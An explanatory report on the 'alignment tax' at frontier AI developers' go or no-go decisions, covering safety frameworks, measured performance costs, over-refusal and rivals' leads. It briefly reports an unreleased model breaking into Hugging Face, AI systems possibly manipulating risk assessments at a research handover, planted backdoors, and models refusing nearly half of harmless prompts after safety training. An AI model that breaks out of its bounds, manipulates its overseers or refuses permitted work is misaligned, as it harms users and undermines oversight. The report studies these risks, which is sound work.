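# The cost of AI safety techniques at a frontier developer's go or no-go decision

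## The decision, the alignment tax and what makes a technique ready

AI safety techniques are methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or the system's own bad behavior. They include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does while it works, and cutting off its access to the internet. Each technique uses computing power or staff time, makes the model less useful, or causes delay. These drawbacks matter most at a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, because it must repeatedly decide whether to go ahead with a more capable model while rivals are close behind.

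In one such decision, a developer has finished training a new model and could make it a good deal safer by adding a safeguard. This would take two months, and the nearest rival is three months behind. The developer would then have a one-month lead, which a small error in its guess about the rival could wipe out. It could keep the full three months by going ahead without the safeguard and taking the risk. Everyone involved may agree that the safeguard works but still disagree about whether the company can accept the delay now.

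### Four kinds of decision

How much those two months matter depends on what they delay. A go or no-go decision is a choice to proceed with, delay, restrict or stop a step in a model's development or use. A developer makes one when it decides whether to continue a training run, let its own staff start using a model, release the model, or let AI systems take over research.

Delaying training leaves expensive hardware idle or doing less valuable work, and it delays everything that depends on the model. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones went ahead. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.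 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the company's new security standards, but gave no total in money or weeks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

When a developer postpones internal use, customers aren't kept waiting, but its researchers go without a better tool. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company also did this with a model trained for long-running tasks, suspending staff access after the model failed in new ways and restoring limited access once it had added evaluations and monitoring. Such tools now do much of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" of AI effort for every human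 workday, and by OpenAI's own count its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. These figures overstate the loss from a delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement between the two. That loss still affects the next model, though, so a delay in internal use can reduce a developer's lead even if the public never hears of it.

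Delaying a release costs the developer revenue, and some customers may switch to a rival and stay there. The delay doesn't have to slow research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. A release is also the easiest step to do partially, because the developer can offer the model to vetted users first or switch off some functions.

Handing research over to AI systems is the step where a delay could set a developer back most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists, as one sign of fully automated AI research, developing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Suppose a handover did make research five times faster. A developer that waited two months would then make two months of progress instead of ten, a loss of eight. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers with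 AI assistants already work faster than they did in 2024, but delaying a release by two months would hold back research far less. The risk is also greatest at the handover. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this stage, because AI systems may by then be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment and could manipulate it.

OpenAI arranges its safeguards similarly. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment. It has no separate stage for a handover of research, though both companies' policies treat automated research as a capability threshold.

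### Who decides, and on what documents

Those policies are safety frameworks, published documents in which a developer links its models' capabilities to safeguards and to decisions about development and release. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The central document is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticize it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, receive the decision afterwards.

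A developer sometimes argues that its model adds little danger because other companies' models pose the same danger anyway. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and requires more approval than usual when it plays a major role in a decision to move forward. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it writes shorter analyses in between. It publishes one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it publishes within 30 days of recognizing the greater risk, so the analysis can come out after the decision to use the model. The next Risk Report reviews how the company made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable.

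At OpenAI, staff run automated evaluations on a model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers how severe harm could occur, the planned protections, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

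A model that reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity, must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

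This framework is changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company had concluded that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The framework fitted training least well, since the existing reports centre on deployment. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this.

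Cost enters these procedures only indirectly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the risk, which favours the less disruptive of two adequate safeguards. Anthropic has to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a long delay would presumably count as a lost benefit. Both companies also have rules that depend on what rivals do. Neither specifies in its framework how many weeks of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

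### The alignment tax

The idea that making AI safe takes extra time is older than these frameworks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) to persuade readers who accepted that an advanced AI could have harmful goals but doubted that preventing this would take much longer. He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One takes every possible shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. In the full text, on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

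If the corner-cutting project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least *T* + min(*T*/2, 2) years. The two-year cap matters only when *T* is more than four. In a race, a careful project with a three-month head start finishes first only if the corner-cutting project takes less than six months.

Yudkowsky's case rests largely on analogy. Engineers test a space probe at great length because nobody can repair it after launch, and NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. The essay also lists specific sources of delay in an AI project. The team must build extra parts for monitoring, approval of each change takes longer, and if a human must review every major action, the project can move only as fast as the reviewer. These examples make it hard to believe that the extra time is zero. They give much less support to the 50% figure, which is not calculated,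 and most of them come from fields that demand unusual reliability. The essay also compares whole projects, while a developer in 2026 usually adds one technique at a time to an existing training process, and a single technique might add days or months.

The comparison between the same system with and without the safety work has lasted, although Yudkowsky did not call the difference a tax in that essay. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used "alignment tax" for the cost of insisting on aligned AI systems, meaning systems that try to do what people want them to do. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, gives the usual definition, which is the extra cost of making sure a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. The cost need not be financial. It includes developers' time, extra computing power and lower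 performance. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, later split it into three kinds.

With no alignment tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. LessWrong's contributors expect reality to fall somewhere between. But for a developer with a rival close behind, a tax becomes prohibitive long before it reaches the maximum. For a company with a three-month lead, a safeguard that reduces performance by 5% and delays release by four months may be as unusable as one that ruins the model.

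Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. The first is to get developers to accept it, which can mean persuading a single developer or, as the EA Forum's entry on the term adds, helping several to coordinate so that they all do. The second is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the algorithms already in use. In the opening example, the first response would be an agreement under which the rival installs the safeguard too, or a management willing to give up two months of lead. The second would be research that cuts the two months to two weeks. Reducing the tax also makes it easier to persuade a developer to accept it.

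### Three tests of readiness

A technique is ready for a developer to adopt at a given decision when it passes three tests. It can pass any two and still fail the third. The technique must work on the particular model being considered. The developer must be able to install it before the date of the decision. And the delay or lost usefulness it causes must fit within the safety budget, which is the most the developer will accept for the sake of safety at that decision.

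Before OpenAI gave staff the long-running model, it ran evaluations that were already in place and that it could clearly afford. They had worked on earlier models but did not work well enough on this one. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and the evaluations missed the new kinds of failure that followed.

In August 2026, a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused because they had not yet moved to new environments isolated from the internet and from other internal networks. Isolating a model's workspace this way is a familiar security measure, and OpenAI had already accepted the tradeoffs, so the obstacle was timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists several developers' general commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before they can put the right safeguards in place.

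A safety technique could be ruled out solely because it makes a model less useful. "Unlearning", the removal of a dangerous capability from a model, could be an example. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that unlearning has so far remained technically elusive and that it may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Even if a laboratory solved the technical problem and could apply the method overnight, the damage to useful work could still rule it out. For example, a biology model with no knowledge of virology is of little use to vaccine developers.

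The timing and cost tests are partly interchangeable because the developer can postpone the decision. In the opening example, the safeguard is two months late for a decision today. If the developer waits two months, the safeguard is ready in time, but the delay counts against the safety budget. That budget is the developer's lead over its rival minus a reserve, the time it wants to keep for problems after the decision. With a three-month lead and a one-month reserve, the budget is two months and the safeguard just fits. With a six-week reserve, the budget is about six weeks and the safeguard does not fit.

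Google DeepMind's research explicitly aims for techniques that can be installed quickly. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that makes it possible "to quickly implement the mitigations if it becomes necessary". They therefore focus primarily on "mitigations that can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline". They also suggest that developers forecast when a model will reach a dangerous capability and prepare safeguards accordingly. This guidance is for choosing research projects and does not bind the company at any particular release.

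The paper acknowledges a drawback to preferring speed. Approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time, while those available sooner tend to be more ad hoc and to have "rough edges". A laboratory that selects its research for quick installation will have more to install when the decision comes, but it may have less reason to believe that those measures will work on a model far more capable than the ones it tested them on.

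## Measuring what a technique costs

A developer measures its lead over a rival in months, but researchers who test a safety technique usually report a lower benchmark score, the cost of computing power or the weeks their staff spent. Before the developer can compare any of these losses with its safety budget, it has to decide which ones to count and convert them into time.

### Three taxes, three kinds of competitiveness

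Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three things a developer gives up to align a model. The performance tax is the loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, such as researchers' time, computing power and pay for people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, into one aligned well enough to deploy.

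The same project can have a low tax of one kind and a high tax of another. Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, but the alignment work took about nine months (later models needed about three). Leike notes that most of the development cost doesn't depend on the model's size, but that in practice developers probably spend more on aligning a larger model because its higher cost justifies more effort.

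There is a little evidence on how much effort a larger model actually needs. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on small classifiers trained to resist attacks. The computing power needed to bring the attacks' success rate under 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining compute grows faster than that with model size. In a pilot on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions and about zero for correcting false answers. The results for sycophancy and for a planted backdoor were too uncertain to classify. Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

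Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, while *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares it with rival systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as they do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it at about the same time. A technique can therefore incur Leike's taxes without making a system less competitive, for example if every developer installs the same monitor.

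Whether capability, price or development time matters most depends on how projects compete. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system past some threshold improves so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project loses that race if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy over several decades, the 100 days hardly matter, and price and quality decide the outcome.

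### Stating lost performance as computing power

It is hard to know how much a five-point drop on a test matters. Leike proposes measuring it by how much extra inference compute, the computing power used to run a model after training, the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If it needs T% more, the alignment tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is to have the model write several answers and keep the best.

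If the aligned model always has to write two answers to match one from the unaligned model, its inference compute doubles, which is a 100% tax. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it writes 130 answers per 100 tasks (90 + 40), so the tax is 30%. Leike's post gives 40%, from 4 × 10%, but this treats all four answers on the harder tasks as extra, although the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. By the same method, always writing two answers would be a 200% tax. In general, the tax is *f* × (*n* − 1) for a model that needs *n* answers on a fraction *f* of its tasks and one on the rest.

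This measure works only where more attempts help and the developer has some way to pick the best one. If a developer has removed a model's knowledge of virology, more attempts won't restore it. The measure also ignores waiting time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a similar "monitorability tax", the extra compute and slight loss of capability from running a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. The paper notes that this tax also leaves out waiting time. A model can write ten answers in parallel in about the time it takes to write one, but it needs more time to write a chain of reasoning ten times as long.

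### Which measure suits which decision

For a public release, extra compute works much like a higher price. Customers who connect their software to a model through an API can easily switch to a competitor. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because a company that is 10% more expensive could lose many customers in the long run. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. Leike acknowledges that this is weak evidence because the products also differed in other ways.

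AI systems that do alignment research inside a company don't have to compete for customers. Suppose that aligning each new model would take research worth 1% of the model's development cost, and that using aligned AI systems for this research adds a 1,000% tax. The research then costs 11% of the model's development cost, which a developer could probably bear. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for this use. The hundredfold figure requires a smaller starting share, though, because at 1% it would make the research as expensive as developing the model. At 0.1%, the research would cost about a tenth as much as the model. The argument also holds only if the tax doesn't keep rising from one generation of models to the next. If researchers need to find only one solution that works for all later models, the tax matters only if it pushes the total cost above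 what humanity can raise in time.

Delay is still a problem in this setting. If alignment research falls behind capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike considers a very difficult coordination problem. A company also can't tolerate high taxes on all its internal work. A tenfold tax on every coding agent would delay the next model and shrink the developer's lead.

For decisions about training, internal use and the handover of research, a better measure is how much a safeguard slows the whole developer down. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research measures this using "effective serial speed", the developer's rate of progress towards its goals compared with the rate if it completely ignored the risk from its own AI systems' actions. A safeguard might, for example, hold the developer back as much as slowing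 all of its computing power and labour by 20%. The developer can then compare a monitor that blocks some useful actions with a rule that makes researchers wait for approval.

Nobody can run the same company twice, once with the safeguard and once without, so the figure will usually be an estimate. It also doesn't measure how dangerous a loss of speed is. Shlegeris points out that a developer using it needs a separate model of how its speed affects risk, including the risk that a less careful rival catches up.

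### Converting the cost to months

With an estimate of the slowdown, the conversion is simple:

cost in months = one-off delay + (fractional slowdown × months it lasts)

If a developer spends three weeks (0.75 months) moving its agents to isolated workspaces, and the workspaces then slow research by 5% for ten months, the cost is 0.75 + (0.05 × 10) = 1.25 months. A safeguard that takes two months to install and has no running cost costs more, unless the isolated workspaces have to stay in place for more than 25 months.

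A 5% slowdown here means 5% less progress each month, which makes a project take slightly more than 5% longer. The difference between the two figures grows with the size of the slowdown. A project that takes 20% longer, for example, has lost about 17% of its speed. The estimate must also cover all the work, not just the part the safeguard affects. If monitoring makes coding agents 20% slower, and their work takes up half of a project's schedule, the project takes 12.5% longer, which is a slowdown of about 11%.

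Safety work done in parallel with other launch preparations delays a release only if it takes longer than they do. If safety testing takes four weeks while other staff need five weeks to prepare the servers, the testing doesn't delay the release. If it takes seven weeks, it delays the release by two. The time spent on each step of alignment training mostly does add up, because the steps depend on one another. As Leike describes the process, developers collect example answers, train on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a reward model on those comparisons, and only then begin reinforcement learning.

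A developer can also easily count one loss twice. When engineers spend a month on a safeguard, their salaries belong to the development tax and their absence from other projects slows research, but only the lost research goes into the sum of months. If a safeguard lowers accuracy, the developer can accept the loss or spend compute to restore it, and should count only the option it chooses. If it buys extra chips to restore accuracy, the cost is money, but if it takes them from research, the loss is research time. A slowdown has no effect during a complete pause, so its months start when work resumes. Two slowdowns of 10% on the same work leave 81% of the original speed, so the total loss is 19%, not 20%.

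### What safety training has done to performance

The best-known early measurements come from InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had people rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model rated highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. When the team mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the process, it recovered most of the loss. These are the scores of the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

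| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the old text doubled the training time for this stage, so the team in effect traded a performance tax for a development tax. The trade was worthwhile because all the alignment training together used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. But these numbers are little help in estimating the cost of refusing dangerous requests, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helping the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful.

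Later experiments tested refusals directly on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model called s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Training on DirectRefusal, a dataset of short, blunt refusals, cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but it also cut average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63.4% to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason. The refusal training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so a developer that looked only at the development tax would have thought the technique cost almost nothing.

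A second dataset, SafeChain, includes long reasoning before each refusal. Training on it left accuracy at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. SafeChain looks better on accuracy alone, but it improved safety much less. To avoid comparing techniques at different levels of safety, Canale defines the tax as the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target, or as the training compute equivalent to that loss.

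Much of the damage depended on the training method. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, s1.1-7B, on DirectRefusal, and its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they first had the model rewrite the training examples in its own words, accuracy fell only to 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. They suspect that models lose ability when trained on text unlike their own. This can't be the full explanation, because rewriting another dataset recovered only 3.4 points. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also attributes the loss to training models to imitate finished responses instead of giving them feedback on their own attempts. Imitation changes how the model produces the whole response, even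 though only a few words may matter for safety.

Another approach is to limit how much of the model the training can change. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, also used DirectRefusal, but froze the model's original weights and trained only a small correction to them. Three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as they did under full training, and their reasoning stayed close to its original level. The smallest model reasoned better than before, while the larger two lost a little on some tests. The method is also cheaper than full training. However, it did not work well on a model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason, and it was not tested against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

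Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each step they calculated *g*ₛ, the change to the weights that the safety examples called for, and *g*ᵣ, the change that the reasoning examples called for. Where the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ was negative, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning:

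new *g*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) × *g*ᵣ

On tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8. A 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on the general tests after training, rising from 73.4 to 73.8. The team also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That run used 1,024 chips, so the development tax was substantial.

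Some techniques avoid a separate stage of safety training. One such method adds synthetic text to the data that a model learns from at the start. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes this method, reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as part of its tax. By that standard the method's tax is low, since it needs no new algorithm, but a developer can't add it to a finished model a few weeks before release.

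Together these results make it implausible that safety techniques reduce usefulness by a fixed amount. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other. But most of the experiments used models far smaller than a frontier developer's, and they report how much accuracy was lost but not how much compute would restore it. They are better evidence that a careful method can reduce the loss than of how much accuracy or compute a frontier developer would give up.

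### Over-refusal and other losses that benchmarks miss

A model can keep all its mathematical ability and still become less useful if it starts refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, a model wrongly refused 4.67% of harmless prompts before safety training and 47.67% afterwards. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate. The 7-billion-parameter model's published safety scores match those of the version without the extra training, so the model whose reasoning score barely changed seems to be the one that refused almost half of these prompts. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because the prompts in such tests are designed to resemble dangerous ones.

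Standard benchmarks don't measure how much helpfulness a model loses to safety training, because questions such as geometry problems rarely trigger its safety behaviour. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used prompts that sound sensitive but are safe to answer. They copied four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, removed each copy's tendency to refuse, and had another AI model judge whether the original or the copy gave the more helpful answer. On the test set with prompts closest to the boundary of what is safe, refusals explained most of the original models' loss of helpfulness. On the other two test sets, the difference in refusals was much smaller than the overall loss. The original models often answered, but with less practical detail and narrower coverage, so a developer that counts only refusals will underestimate the loss.

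The loss also varied by language. For most of the models, users writing in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean or Thai generally lost more than those writing in English, and many of them also got weaker protection. Qwen3's non-English users seemed to lose less, but only because its safety behaviour often failed to activate in their languages, so a small measured loss can mean that a safeguard isn't working.

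### The case for a negative tax

Some alignment techniques seem to make models more capable, which would make the tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as its main example. Every leading laboratory adopted it, including some with little apparent concern about catastrophic risk, because it made their models better products. Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF reduced the capabilities of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved those of larger ones. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was more capable than its predecessors and harder to jailbreak.

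Readers raised several objections to the essay, and one reader argued that these comparisons use the wrong baseline. RLHF rewards both helpful and harmless answers, but a developer could reward only the helpful ones. The reader expected such a model to be more capable still, which would mean that the harmless part has a positive tax after all.

In a small experiment close to this comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 60,000 instructions, then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary instructions and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. On sensitive but harmless English prompts, the judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time. This suggests a positive tax, though only on prompts chosen to reveal one.

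The reader who questioned the baseline also pointed out that even a useful safety check takes a little time to run. Someone else argued that spending on alignment is still a tax if the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. Another objection was that even if alignment research made AI more useful on average, a safe system as powerful as the most dangerous ones could still be harder to build. The essay's writers accepted that point and don't claim that a negative tax would remove every tradeoff.

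The choice of baseline matters most for a go or no-go decision. A developer would train its model to follow instructions even if it didn't care about safety, because customers want that. So only the cost of measures it would otherwise skip counts against its safety budget.

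## Estimating the lead and how much of it can be spent

A developer can accept a safeguard that delays it by 1.25 months only if it has that much time to spare. To find out, it has to estimate its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. Nobody can observe that time directly, because it lies in the future and depends on work that rivals keep secret. Researchers instead publish the gap between models that companies have already released, which is easier to measure.

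### Three kinds of gap

Most published estimates of the lead are retrospective. A researcher takes the rival's best released model, finds when the leader first released one as good, and counts the months between the two releases. Scores rarely match exactly, because each company releases a model only every few weeks or months. Suppose the leader released a model that scored 150 in January and one that scored 158 in May, and the rival releases one that scores 154 in July. The rival is six months behind if measured from the January model, which is too long because the rival's model is better than that one, and two months behind if measured from the May model, which is too short because the rival's model is worse. A smooth line through the leader's scores reaches 154 in March, which gives a lead of four months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes these three methods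 and prefers the smooth line.

Release dates don't include the time a company spends using a model internally before release. If the leader uses each model internally for three months before release and its rival does so for one, a four-month gap in release dates means a six-month gap in development. A leading developer that postpones a release to add safeguards will therefore look closer to its rivals than it is.

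A go or no-go decision depends on how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 2 points a month, so the rival is four months behind. If the rival also gains 2 points a month, it will catch up to that level in four months. At 4 points a month it will take two months, and at 1 point a month it will take eight. A follower can sometimes move faster than the leader did, because it already knows that the result is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

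### What the 2026 figures show

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses this index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch found in October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

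The index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take more than six months. The gap is now only four months, which suggests that the frontier has been moving faster. A rival can therefore be as far behind in ability as before but fewer months behind.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this comparison overlaps with the open-weight one. The difference between the seven-month average for Chinese models and the four-month average for open-weight models probably has a lot to do with the years each average covers.

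The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer gap from a single Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April and put about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used benchmarks from five domains and a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half of the tasks would solve three quarters with 200 more points. It compared only publicly released models. Different tests can produce different lags because a developer may have nearly caught up in one field while remaining far behind in another.

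Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking and cost 40% less. Axios concluded that the six-to-12-month lead that had reassured American policymakers might have collapsed. One ranking is thin evidence for that, and passing Opus 4.8 doesn't show that Kimi K3 matched Fable 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June. Still, the result makes April's figure of eight months a poor guide to the lead in July.

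Some widely quoted figures for the lead aren't in months. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. A developer can't convert that difference directly into time, because when the top models all score near the maximum on a test, a small gap may represent a few weeks of work or many months.

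None of these figures measures one top American company's lead over the next, which is the number Anthropic or OpenAI would need most. Older data from Epoch's index suggest that this lead often reverses. Relative to the index's trend, OpenAI was 5.7 months behind in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead in December. Google DeepMind's position ranged from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead within May 2024. A six-month lead over such a company may therefore mean only that it hasn't released its next model yet.

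### From lead to safety budget

The lead minus the reserve is only an upper limit on the safety budget, because the leadership may be willing to spend just part of it:

safety budget = share × (lead − reserve)

If a developer with a four-month lead keeps one month in reserve and is willing to use half of the rest, it has 1.5 months for safeguards. That is enough for the isolated workspaces in the earlier example, which take 1.25 months, but not for a safeguard that takes two. With an eight-month lead, it has 3.5 months, enough for both. Epoch's and CAISI's estimates, published within the same month, would therefore lead to different decisions about the two-month safeguard.

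The budget also depends on which rival the developer wants to stay ahead of. If another American company is one month behind, the budget is zero, even if the best Chinese developer is eight months behind. The developer can base its budget on the eight-month lead only if its leadership would accept being overtaken by the American company, perhaps because they consider it about as careful as their own.

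Uncertainty about the lead further reduces how much of it a developer can spend on safety work. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be two, four or six months. The average is four, so a developer that wants to keep one month in reserve might spend three. If the lead is actually two months, the rival would then overtake it by a month. To be sure of keeping its reserve, the developer could spend only one month, which is two months less than if it knew the lead was four. Better information about rivals can therefore be worth as much as a safeguard that takes less time.

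Each delay also leaves less of the lead for later decisions. If a developer spends 1.5 months of a four-month lead, 2.5 months remain, and the same rule gives a budget of 0.75 months for the next decision and less than two weeks for the one after that. Unless the developer regains ground or its rivals slow down too, it may not have time for a safeguard that would have fit the budget a few months earlier.

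The share of the lead in the formula is the leadership's choice, which is hard to predict from outside. A chief executive who thinks the risk is small may spend none of a long lead. A few companies might spend more than their whole lead, letting a competitor overtake them while they move all their staff and computing power into safety research that the eventual winner could use.

### Theft, faster research and secrecy

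A developer can also lose its lead without spending any of it. A rival that steals the model catches up as soon as it can run the copy. The German broadcaster DW reported that China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind, and it also reported accusations of intellectual property theft. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and other companies that trail the frontier can start from a model like that without stealing it.

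Security work therefore uses some of the lead time that other safeguards could use, but it also protects what is left. For the stage at which AI automates research, Anthropic recommends protection strong enough that even well-resourced attackers, including those backed by top states, would be unlikely to gain much from stealing a model. It puts this at roughly the fourth security level defined by RAND, a research organization. If reaching that standard takes two months, the developer's lead shrinks by two months, but skipping the work risks losing the whole lead at once to theft.

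A leading developer loses much less by slowing down if its rival progresses mostly by stealing its work than if the rival has good ideas of its own. A rival that relies on copying can't get far ahead of the leader. If the leader slows down, the rival soon runs out of new material to copy and has to slow down as well.

A month's delay also gives up more progress as AI speeds up research. In an example from Anthropic's policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in an ordinary year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. If the rate of progress doubles, two such years fit into one, and the increase is 81-fold. A month's delay gives up a factor of about 1.2 in scale at the ordinary rate and about 1.44 at the doubled rate, which is as much as two months' delay at the ordinary rate.

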